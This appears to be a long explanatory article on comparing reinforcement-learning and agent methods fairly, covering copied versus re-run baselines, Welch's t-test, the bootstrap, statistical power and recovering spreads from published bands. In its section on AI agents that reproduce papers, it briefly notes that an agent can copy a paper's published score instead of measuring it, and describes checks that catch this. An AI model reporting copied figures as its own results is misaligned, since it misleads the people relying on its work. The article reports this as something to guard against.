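| Rainbow, standard settings | 1/4 | 20,000 | 0.03 |
| Rainbow, tuned by Kaiser and colleagues | not in Kielak's paper | – | 2.3 |
| Rainbow, van Hasselt and colleagues | 1 | about 98,000 | about 16 |
| Rainbow, Kielak | 8 | 640,000 | 20.4 |
| SimPLe, later version | about 31.5 | about 3.2 million | 10.2 |

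The 16% comes from van Hasselt and colleagues' average scores for each game, and they used slightly different human scores from Kielak's. The 31.5 for SimPLe is Kielak's estimate of what Rainbow would do with the same amount of simulated experience. SimPLe trains its policy with PPO, so the numbers of updates are only roughly comparable.

The first comparison greatly understated how well Rainbow could perform. Tuning for 1 million steps had raised its median score from almost zero to 2.3%, and settings meant for 100,000 steps raised it to between 16% and 20%. On Freeway, where SimPLe's advantage had been greatest, Kielak's Rainbow scored 25.0 against SimPLe's 16.7.

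Van Hasselt and colleagues also tested which of their changes mattered. Updating at every step made more difference than varying how far ahead the learning targets looked. When they kept one update every four steps but used four times as much stored experience in each, Rainbow processed the same amount of data but did significantly worse, so the gain came from updating more often.

Whether Rainbow beat SimPLe depends on the version of SimPLe. Van Hasselt and colleagues copied SimPLe's scores from its first preprint and reported that Rainbow won on 17 of the 26 games, though their table shows 16. Kaiser and colleagues later improved SimPLe, mainly by training its simulated games five times longer. Compared with the new SimPLe scores, the same Rainbow scores are higher on 13 games and lower on 13. Kielak, who used the later SimPLe scores, also found 13 wins each. Kielak's Rainbow has the higher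 median, but SimPLe has the higher mean when calculated from the same table, at about 37% of human level against Rainbow's 29%.

Castro therefore overstated the result in calling the tuned Rainbow significantly stronger than SimPLe, because the two were about equal in the later scores. However, Rainbow needed much less compute. Kielak's version finished within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while the full SimPLe took more than three weeks.

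Kielak's data also don't fully support the conclusion that recent methods improved only because they made more updates. Kielak chose eight updates per step because it gave the best results and does not mention using separate games to make that choice, so Rainbow's score may be slightly inflated. SimPLe still won half of the games. The experiments do show that the original comparison did not separate the effect of a new way of learning from the effect of more updates.

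### Ten methods for language-model agents in one setting

Research on training language models as agents also relies on copied scores because each run is expensive. In self-distillation, a popular approach, a copy of the model sees extra information during training and teaches the model that lacks it. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *More Methods, Better Agents?*, found that most papers on such methods reuse baseline scores from earlier papers instead of running the baselines under a common protocol. Of the ten methods they examined, only one had a source paper that reported repeated evaluations.

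All ten methods were re-run alongside GRPO, a standard method that learns only from whether the agent succeeded. The agents did four text-based tasks (household chores, science experiments, web searches and online shopping), each with three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. Every method was trained for 100 steps and given the same tests, without the teacher's extra information.

GRPO averaged 49.68 over the 12 combinations of task and model. Only two of the ten newer methods scored higher: PCSD (54.26) and AgentOPSD (51.34). Yet each of the ten beat GRPO in at least one combination, so a paper that tested a method on a few favourable combinations could have reported an improvement.

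Although there were 132 training runs, each method had only one per combination, which makes the averages less certain. Zhong and colleagues tested every trained model with eight seeds, which shows how much one model's score varies between tests, but not how much scores would vary between training runs. On the science task with the smallest model, eight of the 11 trained methods scored exactly 0.83 in every test, probably because training had pushed the models into the same useless behaviour. Another run might have avoided this. AgentOPSD's lead of 1.66 points could therefore easily be due to chance.

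Zhong and colleagues also took each method's settings from its paper and code, rather than tuning every method with the same number of trials. All methods therefore share a protocol, but a method whose inventors tuned it for other models may still be at a disadvantage.

### Distrust of a rival's re-run

Readers have good reason to be suspicious of a baseline score produced by a team that wants to beat it. Kaiser and colleagues tuned Rainbow with some care, but their version still reached only a fraction of the score that was possible. Two of the three people who first got a higher score from it, Hessel and van Hasselt, had helped invent Rainbow. A team that re-runs someone else's method will seldom know it as well as its inventors do.

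A partial answer is to print the copied and the re-run score side by side. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *XuanCe*, did this for their library of algorithms. These are some of their results for PPO and the older A2C, where "~" marks an approximate published value:

| Task | PPO, re-run | PPO, published | A2C, re-run | A2C, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,779 | ~1,800 | 1,231 | ~1,000 |
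| Hopper | 3,186 | ~2,330 | 643 | ~900 |
| Walker2d | 3,818 | ~3,460 | 774 | ~850 |
| Swimmer | 102 | ~108 | 39 | ~31 |

Across all the tasks with a published score for these two algorithms, the re-run scored higher in nine cases, lower in three and equal in two. The re-runs were therefore not generally weaker, but Liu and colleagues had a reason to make their library look good, whereas someone proposing a rival method has a reason to make the baselines look weak. A new method that scored 3,000 on HalfCheetah would easily beat the published PPO score but clearly lose to the re-run. Such a large gap between the two PPO scores also suggests that they differ in training budget, task version or protocol, which readers can notice only if the table includes both.

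When the two scores come from the same budget and protocol, a new method should have to beat the higher one. If the re-run is lower, the team may have run the baseline badly. If it is higher, the published score understates what the baseline can do. The invented team's table now looks like this:

| Method | Environment steps | Runs | Average return | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 1 million | 10 | 5,200 | own runs |
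| Baseline | 1 million | 10 | 4,850 | re-run |
| Baseline | 1 million | 5 | ≈ 4,750 | read from a plot, corrected for smoothing |
| Baseline | 3 million | 5 | 5,650 | re-run |
| Baseline | 3 million | 5 | 5,800 | copied from the table |

The new method's lead was 600 points when read from the plot and 450 after the smoothing correction. Against the re-run baseline, it is 350 points, about 7%. A bad re-run is unlikely to explain the remaining lead, because the team's baseline came close to the published score at 3 million steps and slightly exceeded the plotted score at 1 million.

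### Cost, and AI agents that reproduce papers

The procedure takes far more training than the new method's own experiment:

| Stage in the invented example | Runs | Steps per run | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the published score | 5 | 3 million | 15 million |
| Change only the budget | 5 | 1 million | 5 million |
| Tune the baseline | 25 | 1 million | 25 million |
| Repeat the best trial with new seeds | 5 | 1 million | 5 million |
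| Final runs | 10 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Total | 50 | | 60 million |

This is six times the 10 million steps of the new method's ten final runs. For one simulated walking task, it may take a few days on a single machine. For language-model agents, it is often infeasible. The 132 runs of Zhong and colleagues took 12,124 GPU-hours, or about 92 each, so the same 50 runs would take about 4,600 GPU-hours for a single baseline on a single task. A team with less compute should cut tuning trials before it cuts the reproduction, because borrowed settings can replace some of the tuning, but only the reproduction shows that the code works.

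Re-running a baseline also takes labour, and AI agents can now do part of this work. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, along with the material released for each, and asked them to reproduce one central result per paper. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models. The best success rate fell to 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% where it also had to write the code. A team re-running a baseline has to train the model, so the 27% rate is the relevant one, or the 15% rate if the code is missing.

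Wang and colleagues found much higher rates. Their four AI agents reproduced 76.4% of 1,029 results when they had the paper and the original code. The rate rose to 92.6%, and the agents cost about a fifth less to run, when they also had a repaired version of the code, installation instructions, scripts to launch each experiment and a written guide, all prepared in advance by another AI system.

The gap between the two studies comes largely from the choice of tasks and models. Wang and colleagues tested the agents only on results that people had already reproduced. If the agents had failed on all the others, they would have reproduced about 54% of the 1,463 results with the original code. Many of the tasks also required only evaluating a trained model. Salunkhe and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, while Wang and colleagues used three Claude models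 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Agents will probably soon exceed both sets of rates.

Wang and colleagues included only the results of each paper's own method in their tasks, not its baselines. Their rates are still relevant to the hypothetical team, which takes its baseline score from the paper that introduced the baseline. The rates are of little use for judging a score taken from another paper's comparison table, where the settings are often harder to find. Neither study asked agents to change the training budget or tune a method fairly against a rival, so a team that delegates those stages has to check that work itself.

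The evaluation also has to check that the agent measured the score itself. The agent can copy the published number from the paper, which is easier than training for 3 million steps. In both studies, a separate AI system traced every reported number back to the program and logs that produced it. Salunkhe and colleagues gave a score of zero to any run that merely repeated the paper's value.

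## Testing a difference when the individual runs are available

After the re-run, the hypothetical team has ten final scores for each method, all from 1 million training steps under one protocol. The new method averages 5,200 with a standard deviation of 600 between runs, and the baseline averages 4,850 with a standard deviation of 700. Another ten runs of each would give different averages, so the team has to check whether two equally good methods could easily differ by 350 points by chance.

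### Why runs count and episodes don't

Each run's score contains luck from training, which stays with the trained policy however often the team tests it, and luck from the particular episodes in the test. For N runs with E test episodes each:

variance of a method's average = (training variance + episode variance / E) / N

Adding runs shrinks both terms, but adding test episodes shrinks only the second. If the team tests each policy for 100 episodes and single-episode scores have a standard deviation of 1,000, the test noise in each run's score has a standard deviation of only 100. Testing for 10,000 episodes instead would reduce the new method's standard deviation between runs from 600 to about 592.

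If the team counted episodes as the sample, it would have 1,000 scores per method and a p-value below one in a billion. That would be good evidence that these ten trained policies are better on average than the other ten, but the paper's claim is about the algorithm, which has produced only ten policies. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained on random rewards, likewise notes that its 200 test questions are not 200 independent training runs.

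The relative size of training luck and testing luck varies widely. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent three times with almost the same recipe. The runs' average scores were within 1.6 points of each other on the core benchmarks and within 2.0 on the others. Retesting one of the models changed its score by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, and by about 11 points on one that has only 50 tasks. On a single small benchmark, then, retesting can change the score more than retraining can.

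The core averages of the three runs had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but with so few runs the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 5. Even this rough estimate is a reason to doubt small differences. Raoof and colleagues also compared eight sources of training data with one run each, and five of them scored between 15.1 and 16.2, so the order of those five means little.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, found the opposite when they retrained an agent that operates websites. Testing the same model again gave the same result, but training the same configuration again could give a very different one. In one case, the agent clicked the right button on 5% of test screens after the first training run and 86% after the second.

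On their hardest task, almost half of the variation came from the batch of practice data. When they made "new" batches by taking subsets of a single batch, the standard deviation halved from 0.36 to 0.18 and the complete failures disappeared. A new run therefore needs its own data, its own starting weights and a fresh draw of anything else that would normally vary. Runs that share any of these are not fully independent, and the spread between them is too small.

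### Welch's t-test on the re-run

Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that the two methods have equal spreads. It divides the difference by its standard error:

t = (x₁ − x₂) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

Here x is a method's average score, s its standard deviation between runs and N its number of runs. The standard deviations are themselves estimates, so the test compares t with a bell curve whose tails are thicker when there are few runs. The degrees of freedom, ν, set the thickness:

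ν = (s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)² / [ (s₁²/N₁)²/(N₁ − 1) + (s₂²/N₂)²/(N₂ − 1) ]

In the example, the calculation is:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| s₁²/N₁ = 600² / 10 | 36,000 |
| s₂²/N₂ = 700² / 10 | 49,000 |
| Standard error of the difference = √85,000 | 292 |
| t = 350 / 292 | 1.20 |
| ν = 85,000² / (36,000²/9 + 49,000²/9) | 17.6 |
| p-value, two-sided | about 0.25 |
| 95% interval = 350 ± 2.10 × 292 | about −260 to 960 |

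The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two methods were equally good. Chance would then produce a gap of 350 points or more in about a quarter of such comparisons, which is far from the conventional significance threshold of p < 0.05. The interval is more informative because it gives the range of differences compatible with the data, from the new method being 260 points worse to it being 960 points better.

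Statistical software does all of this in one line. In Python's SciPy library, use of `ttest_ind` with the option `equal_var=False` runs this test. Without that option, the function runs the older test, which assumes equal spreads.

The test assumes independent runs and roughly bell-shaped scores. A rare failure breaks the second assumption. If one of the new method's ten runs had collapsed to 1,500 instead of scoring 5,200, the method's average would have fallen to 4,830, its standard deviation would have risen to about 1,300, and its lead would have vanished. The team should therefore plot all 20 scores before trusting the averages.

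### Identical methods that look different

In the best-known false positive in the field, Henderson and colleagues split ten identically configured TRPO runs into two groups of five and compared them, obtaining t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Both figures are averages over the whole training curve. In a single test comparing five final scores with five others, t = −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002.

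The experiment shows that a misleading split exists, but not that such splits are common. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. The most extreme split compares the five best runs with the five worst, which would give a p-value of about 0.003 for ten typical scores from a normal distribution.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah, both from the same implementation of DDPG, an older control algorithm. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, so the first set appeared to be better. They then measured how often such false positives occur.

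One study estimated the rate of false alarms by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of the same algorithm and testing each pair for a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's test found one slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time. The bootstrap, another popular method, did so about 10% of the time.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the scores the team already has, without assuming a bell curve. For one task, the procedure is:

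1. Draw ten scores at random from the new method's ten, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the baseline.
2. Subtract the baseline's average from the new method's.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the differences.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. They are the ends of a 95% interval, and the difference counts as significant if the interval excludes zero.

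For the invented scores, this gives an interval of roughly −190 to 890, about 12% narrower than Welch's. The data are the same, so the extra precision is an illusion. Resampling ten scores slightly underestimates their spread, and the bootstrap does not widen the interval to allow for a spread estimated from few runs. Assuming bell-shaped scores and equal spreads, the consequences are roughly:

| Runs per method | Bootstrap interval compared with the t-test's | False alarms at an intended 5% |
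|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% narrower | 12% |
| 10 | 12% narrower | 8% |
| 20 | 6% narrower | 6% |
| 50 | 2% narrower | 5.5% |

This agrees fairly well with the 10% that Colas and colleagues measured on real runs.

In a later study, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six tests on artificial scores with several shapes, and on 192 real runs each of SAC and TD3. Every test had conditions in which it raised too many false alarms:

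| Test | When false alarms exceed the intended 5% |
|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | About 10% in some cases where one method's scores are skewed; slightly too many with fewer than 10 runs and two-peaked scores |
| Bootstrap | Far too many unless there are more than about 40 runs |
| Permutation test, which shuffles the method labels | Too many with very few runs; they advise against it below 10 |
| Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks | More than 10% for two-peaked scores with unequal spreads; worse with more runs if only one method's scores are skewed |

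The Mann–Whitney test does poorly even though textbooks often recommend it for data that don't follow a bell curve. It works only if both methods' score distributions have the same shape, and those of a new method and its baseline may well differ. When the shape is in doubt, Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test with a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.01.

Patterson and colleagues prefer the bootstrap as the default because it assumes little about the scores, and they switch to the t-distribution only after checking the shape of the score distribution. They do not claim that the bootstrap works with few runs. It needed about 20 runs to give accurate intervals on Puddle World because of DQN's rare failures there. With the ten runs in their example, four of five kinds of interval missed the true average, and the one that contained it was too wide to be useful. Colas and colleagues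 asked for at least 20 runs in 2018 and 50 in 2019, and nobody in this debate defends bootstrapping five runs on a single task.

### Overlapping intervals

Many readers compare two methods by checking whether their error bars overlap. In the example, each method's 95% interval is its average plus or minus 2.26 standard errors, which gives 4,771 to 5,629 for the new method and 4,349 to 5,351 for the baseline. These intervals overlap and the difference is not significant, but overlap alone does not show that a difference is not significant.

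Suppose the new method had averaged 5,550 with the same spread. Its interval would run from 5,121 to 5,979 and overlap the baseline's by 230 points. But Welch's test would give p of about 0.03, and the interval for the difference, about 90 to 1,310, would exclude zero.

The two half-widths, 429 and 501, add up to 930, so the overlap rule requires a lead of 930 points. The correct test requires about 613, because large errors in opposite directions are unlikely to occur together, and independent errors therefore add as squares. Henderson and colleagues correctly concluded that one difference was not significant (p = 0.334), but wrongly gave the overlap of the two intervals as the reason. Agarwal and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the difference itself whenever the separate intervals overlap.

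Bars that show one standard error cause the opposite mistake, which is to take a gap between them as proof of a difference. In the example, such bars would stop touching at a lead of 411 points, where p is still about 0.18. If the two methods were equally good, a reader using this rule would wrongly find a difference far more than 5% of the time.

### How many runs a difference needs

A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it finds a difference of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for 80%. The number of runs needed for each method is approximately:

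N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / Δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a threshold of 0.05, the 0.84 to 80% power, and Δ is the true difference the team wants to detect. For a lead of 350 points:

N = 7.85 × (360,000 + 490,000) / 122,500 ≈ 54.5

The team would need about 55 runs per method, or 110 million steps in total, to have a good chance of confirming a lead of this size. With the ten runs per method it used, the chance was about 20%. Confirming a lead half as large, 175 points, would take 218 runs per method.

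Colas and colleagues simulated the power of Welch's test for bell-shaped scores. They express the difference in standard deviations, which makes their results usable for any task:

| Runs per method | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1 | Difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | – |
| 50 | 69% | – | – |
| 100 | 94% | – | – |

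The lead in the invented example is 0.54 standard deviations, so the left-hand column applies. With three runs per method, a test is no more likely to detect such a difference than to give a false positive. In the same simulations, the bootstrap detected the smallest difference more often, 30% of the time with two runs and 21% with five. But real power can't fall as runs are added, so most of those detections must have been due to chance.

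The real difference between SAC and TD3 was easier to detect. SAC led by about 0.93 standard deviations on HalfCheetah, and detecting that with 80% power took 10 to 15 runs per method. Although this is a large difference, the usual five runs would have missed it more than half the time.

Two recent studies give similar figures for other kinds of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, uses the same formula with a run-to-run standard deviation of 5 points. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without memory in small grid worlds. It pairs runs of the two methods for its test, which can reduce noise if both runs in a pair face the same conditions.

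| Difference to detect | Runs per method, language models | Runs per method, grid worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | – | 3 |
| 10 points | – | 11 |
| 5 points | 16 | 43 |
| 3 points | 44 | – |
| 2 points | 99 | – |

The number of runs needed also depends on the choice of score. If the grid-world comparison recorded only whether each run had learned the task, detecting a 10-point difference would take 93 runs instead of 11, because a yes-or-no result discards most of the information.

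In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), too few runs initially hid a difference. Its method was not significantly better than the baselines with five runs each, but with 15 it beat every baseline at p < 0.002. In a simulation based on the first five runs, the test's estimated power was 33% with five runs, 69% with ten and 84% with 15.

Calculations of how many runs are needed rely on a standard deviation that may itself come from only a few runs. In an example from Colas and colleagues, detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations takes 17 runs per method. A pilot study of five runs can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, and the formula would then give only seven. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more final runs than the formula requires.

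The team should also avoid basing Δ on the lead it has just observed, because that lead is partly luck. With ten runs per method and these spreads, an observed lead is significant only if it exceeds about 613 points. If the true lead is 350, every significant result overstates it by at least 75%. A better Δ is the smallest improvement that would make someone switch methods.

Finally, the team has to fix the number of runs before testing. If it keeps adding runs and testing again until p drops below 0.05, it will eventually find a difference even if none exists. Testing twice, at equally spaced points, raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 8%, and testing five times raises it to about 14%. Because the team has already seen p = 0.25, it should train 55 new runs per method and test those once.

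### Gains measured in a single run

A single run of each method gives no estimate of the spread between runs, so the difference can't be tested and even its direction is uncertain. If the hypothetical new method is 350 points better, the baseline would still come out ahead about 35% of the time with one run each, and about 12% of the time with ten runs each.

Sahu and Pandey made a similar calculation for agents that operate computers, a field in which papers often report one run. They combined a published gain of 7.7 points on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, with the spread of about 30 points they had measured when retraining their own agent. A single run would then give the wrong sign in 33% to 44% of cases, or in 25% to 34% if the gain were 20 points.

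This is a stress test of the practice and is only weak evidence about the AndroidWorld result. The spread comes from the less stable tasks in their experiments, where they measured how often the agent clicked one button. A score averaged over many tasks should vary less. If AndroidWorld scores varied only as much as the averages in Raoof and colleagues' three runs, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, a 7.7-point gain would almost never have the wrong sign. A reader can't tell from a single run which of these situations applies.

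Runs on Sahu and Pandey's hardest task also fell into two groups. About 40% scored near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80, so almost none scored near the average. The evidence for two peaks is only suggestive, with p = 0.07 for ten runs and p = 0.38 for five. They estimate that detecting the 0.18 difference between the averages of two of their unstable tasks would take about 46 runs of each.

### For and against significance tests

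Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether and recommend reporting the size of the difference with a confidence interval instead. They object that a threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or no, and that readers misunderstand both answers. A result that misses the threshold does not show that two methods are equal, since the experiment may have been too small. With enough runs, any trivial difference becomes significant. For example, with 1,000 runs of each invented method, a lead of 60 points, or about 1%, would have p of about 0.04.

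Henderson and colleagues argue that scores vary so much between seeds that a paper needs some measure of whether a higher average reflects a better method. A paper that says its method "outperforms" another is making a yes-or-no claim, whether or not it tests that claim. A significance test with a threshold fixed in advance limits how often papers claim a difference where none exists, whereas readers who judge confidence intervals by eye tend to fall back on checking whether they overlap.

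The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Welch's 95% interval excludes zero exactly when p is below 0.05, so reporting the interval also reports the result of the test. The interval also gives the range of differences that fit the data, which is lost when a paper reports only that a difference is "significant". Agarwal and colleagues prefer the bootstrap, but they note that it is less useful on a single task with few runs, and propose pooling runs from many tasks instead.

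Some papers report significance tests but treat them only as descriptive. *Debate2Create* (2025), which uses language models to design robots, does this with Welch's tests on three runs per method. It treats the effect size, the difference divided by the standard deviation, as more informative at that sample size and counts values above 2 as large. But with three runs per method, an effect size above 2 is nearly the same condition as p below 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, so reporting the effect size instead adds no evidence.

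The hypothetical team can satisfy both sides by reporting the difference, its interval, the test and the number of runs: "After 1 million steps, the new method scored 350 points higher than the re-run baseline (95% interval −260 to 960; Welch's t-test, p = 0.25; ten runs each)." The team cannot conclude that its method outperforms the baseline or that the two perform equally well, because a true lead of 700 points would fit these data as well as no lead. A paper with many such tests also needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

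## Testing against a published mean and spread

If the hypothetical team had been unable to re-run the baseline, it would have only the average, the band and the number of runs from the earlier paper, not the individual scores. Welch's test uses only these three numbers for each method. In SciPy, the function `ttest_ind_from_stats` takes all six, again with `equal_var=False`. But averages and spreads don't show the shape of the data, so the team couldn't see whether one collapsed run produced most of the baseline's spread.

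Liao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping*, tested their own results this way. They added reward terms based on the robot's energy to SAC, and the average return on the four-legged Ant task rose from 3,157 ± 182 to 4,183 ± 174, with five runs per method. They label the ± as a standard deviation, so readers can repeat the test. The standard error of the difference is √((182² + 174²) / 5), or 113, and the 95% interval for the gain is 766 to 1,286, as they report. On Hopper, the gain from 2,520 ± 405 to 3,354 ± 354 gives p = 0.0087. If the ± values had been standard errors, p on Hopper would have been about 0.16.

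### Recovering a standard deviation

Papers print spreads in several forms, and most can be converted. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, gives the standard rules. For N runs:

standard deviation = standard error × √N

standard deviation = half-width of the 95% interval × √N / t*

Here t* is the value from Student's t-distribution for N runs, which is 2.776 for five runs and 2.262 for ten. It approaches 1.96 as N grows.

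In Cochrane's example, 25 patients have a mean of 32.1 and a 95% confidence interval from 30.0 to 34.2. The half-width is 2.1 and t* is 2.064, so the standard deviation is 2.1 × √25 / 2.064 = 5.09. Using 1.96 instead of t* would give 5.36, which is 5% higher. With five runs, using 1.96 would overstate the standard deviation by 42%.

A reader therefore needs to know how the earlier authors calculated their interval. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives its formula, which uses 1.96. With five runs, such an interval contains the true average only about 88% of the time, but authors still call it a 95% interval.

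You can also calculate a spread from a published p-value. Suppose the baseline's original paper reported that it beat an older method by 900 points, with five runs each and p = 0.02 in an ordinary t-test. With ten runs in total, that p-value corresponds to t = 2.90, so the standard error of the difference was 900 / 2.90 = 311. Dividing by √(1/5 + 1/5) gives a standard deviation of about 490, assuming both methods had the same spread. If the paper reports only "p < 0.05", Cochrane suggests using 0.05, which gives the largest spread compatible with the claim. A result reported only as "not significant" doesn't give a number to use in this calculation.

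### One band, several verdicts

In an invented example, the baseline's curve, from five runs, is at 4,600 after 1 million steps, with a band of 500 points on either side. The new method averages 5,200 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 600.

If the band shows one standard deviation, the test is:

t = (5,200 − 4,600) / √(600²/10 + 500²/5) = 600 / √(36,000 + 50,000) = 2.05

With 9.6 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.07. If the band shows one standard error, 500 is already the uncertainty of the average, so the second term becomes 500², or 250,000, t falls to 1.12, and p rises to 0.31. If the band is a t-based 95% interval, the standard error is 500 / 2.776 = 180, which gives t = 2.29 and p = 0.04.

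The table adds two other readings:

| What the band shows | Baseline's standard deviation | t | p | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval, t-based | 403 | 2.29 | 0.04 | 30 to 1,170 |
| One standard deviation | 500 | 2.05 | 0.07 | −60 to 1,260 |
| 95% interval, using 1.96 | 570 | 1.89 | 0.09 | −130 to 1,330 |
| Half a standard deviation | 1,000 | 1.24 | 0.27 | −620 to 1,820 |
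| One standard error | 1,118 | 1.12 | 0.31 | −760 to 1,960 |

The same plot can therefore show a significant lead, a lead just short of significance, or almost no evidence of a lead. The lead is significant only with the t-based interval, and even that result is fragile. The error in reading the line is about 86 points, which adds 86², or about 7,400, to the sum under the square root. This lowers t from 2.29 to 2.18 and raises p to about 0.05. Correcting for a smoothed curve cuts the lead to 450 points and raises the smallest p in the table to 0.11.

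The band might also run from the worst run to the best. Cochrane advises against estimating a standard deviation from a range. For example, a common rule of thumb divides the range by four, which here gives 250. But 250 is impossible, because five runs with a lowest score of 4,100, a highest of 5,100 and an average of 4,600 must have a standard deviation between 354 and 500. The p-value would then be between 0.03 and 0.07, so this reading would not settle the question either.

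### Finding out what the band means

Well-known papers differ in what the shading around a learning curve shows, so readers can't rely on a convention. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), which introduced TD3, shades half a standard deviation around its learning curves. In *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which introduced SAC, the shading runs from the lowest to the highest of five runs.

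The meaning of a reported spread can change even within a paper. In the TD3 paper, the ± in the main table is one standard deviation, while the figure shows half of one. Liao and colleagues shade one standard error in one figure and one standard deviation in another. With five runs, the standard deviation band is 2.2 times as wide as the standard error band for the same data.

Some published spreads measure variation across tasks rather than across training runs. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the ± in the main table is the standard deviation across 20 test tasks. It reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty, so it can't be used in Welch's test.

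To find out what a figure's error bars show, the team should look first in the caption, then in the description of the experiments, the appendix and the plotting code. Many recent papers also end with a conference checklist on statistical reporting. The one in *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an instruction to make clear whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. If none of these sources gives the answer, the team can write to the authors.

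Medical reviewers, who routinely copy spreads from papers, often confuse standard errors with standard deviations. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson, 2025) lists this among the most common data-entry errors and recommends that two people extract every number independently. *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up* (Sandercock, 2024) cites a review that found statistical errors in 45% of meta-analyses, most often this one. Mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation makes the baseline look more precise than it is, so it tends to produce false findings of a difference.

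When a published spread is unlabelled, *Tip for data extraction for meta-analysis*, from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM), suggests comparing it with the spreads in other studies. This works well for trials with 50 patients, where the standard deviation is seven times the standard error, but less well for five runs. The team's ten re-runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of 700 at 1 million steps, so the true value could be anywhere from about 480 to 1,280. The standard deviation of a five-run sample can also be far from the true value, so the re-runs are compatible with a published standard deviation of 403, 500 or 1,118.

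If the meaning of the band remains unknown, the team should report all three main results: "The source does not define its band. Welch's test gives p = 0.07 if the band is a standard deviation, 0.31 if it is a standard error and 0.04 if it is a t-based 95% interval." If the team reported only the 0.04, it would be choosing the definition that suits its claim.

### When the paper prints no spread

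Many tables give only a baseline's average. In their main TD3 table, Fujimoto and colleagues report a standard deviation for TD3 but not for the six methods they compare it with.

In the invented example, the baseline's published average of 4,600 comes from only a few runs, so it may be too high or too low by chance. A test that treats it as an exact number ignores this uncertainty. Testing the new method's runs against a fixed 4,600 gives t = 600 / √36,000 = 3.16 and p = 0.012. But if the two methods were equally good and the baseline's standard deviation were 500, this test would find a false difference about 18% of the time instead of 5%.

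The shortcut is still useful as a best case. Any spread in the baseline weakens the evidence, so a lead that fails this test can't be significant. With the new method's ten runs, no lead below about 430 points can be significant.

For a larger lead, the team can calculate the largest baseline standard deviation at which the lead would still be significant. For a lead of 600 points and five baseline runs, this limit is about 440. The new method's standard deviation is 600, so the baseline's scores would have to vary noticeably less than the new method's. If the team corrects the curve for smoothing, the limit falls to about 180, and it is hard to believe that the baseline varies so little. The lead is therefore probably not significant.

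The same calculation can also support a claim. On Ant, TD3 averaged 4,372 ± 1,000 over ten runs, while the TD3 team's re-tuned version of the older method DDPG averaged 889. If DDPG also had ten runs, its standard deviation would have to reach about 4,800, more than five times its average, before TD3's lead stopped being significant. A reader can therefore accept the lead without knowing DDPG's spread. On HalfCheetah, TD3 scored 9,637 ± 859 and DDPG scored 8,577. There, a DDPG standard deviation of about 1,320, only 1.5 times TD3's, would make the lead insignificant, so the table doesn't show whether it is significant. Both comparisons are biased because they use the best scores during training.

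The team could also borrow a standard deviation from another paper that trained the same baseline on the same task. Cochrane accepts this when only a few values are missing, but advises repeating the analysis with other assumptions. Using the new method's standard deviation of 600 for the invented baseline gives p of about 0.10. The team should state when a result uses a borrowed standard deviation, because nobody measured it for the published score.

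### Claimed gains on robot-manipulation benchmarks

Returns have no fixed upper limit, so a reader can infer little about their possible spread from the average alone. With success rates, each attempt either succeeds or fails, so the average limits how much the outcomes can vary. A reader can therefore sometimes settle a comparison from two percentages.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* to audit claims of progress in teaching robot arms to handle objects. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on one benchmark, LIBERO. Most give only an average success rate. For each claim, the audit compared the new score with the previous best score quoted in the same paper.

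The audit's test assumes that both policies attempt the same situations. It is a paired Wald test, which divides the gain by its estimated standard error:

Z = D / √( S/(S − 1) × Σ (sₜ − dₜ²/S) )

D is the total number of extra successes the new policy achieved, and S is the number of attempts per task. For each task t, dₜ is the number of extra successes and sₜ is the number of attempts on which the two policies had different outcomes. The sum runs over all tasks. A gain is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test if Z exceeds 1.645.

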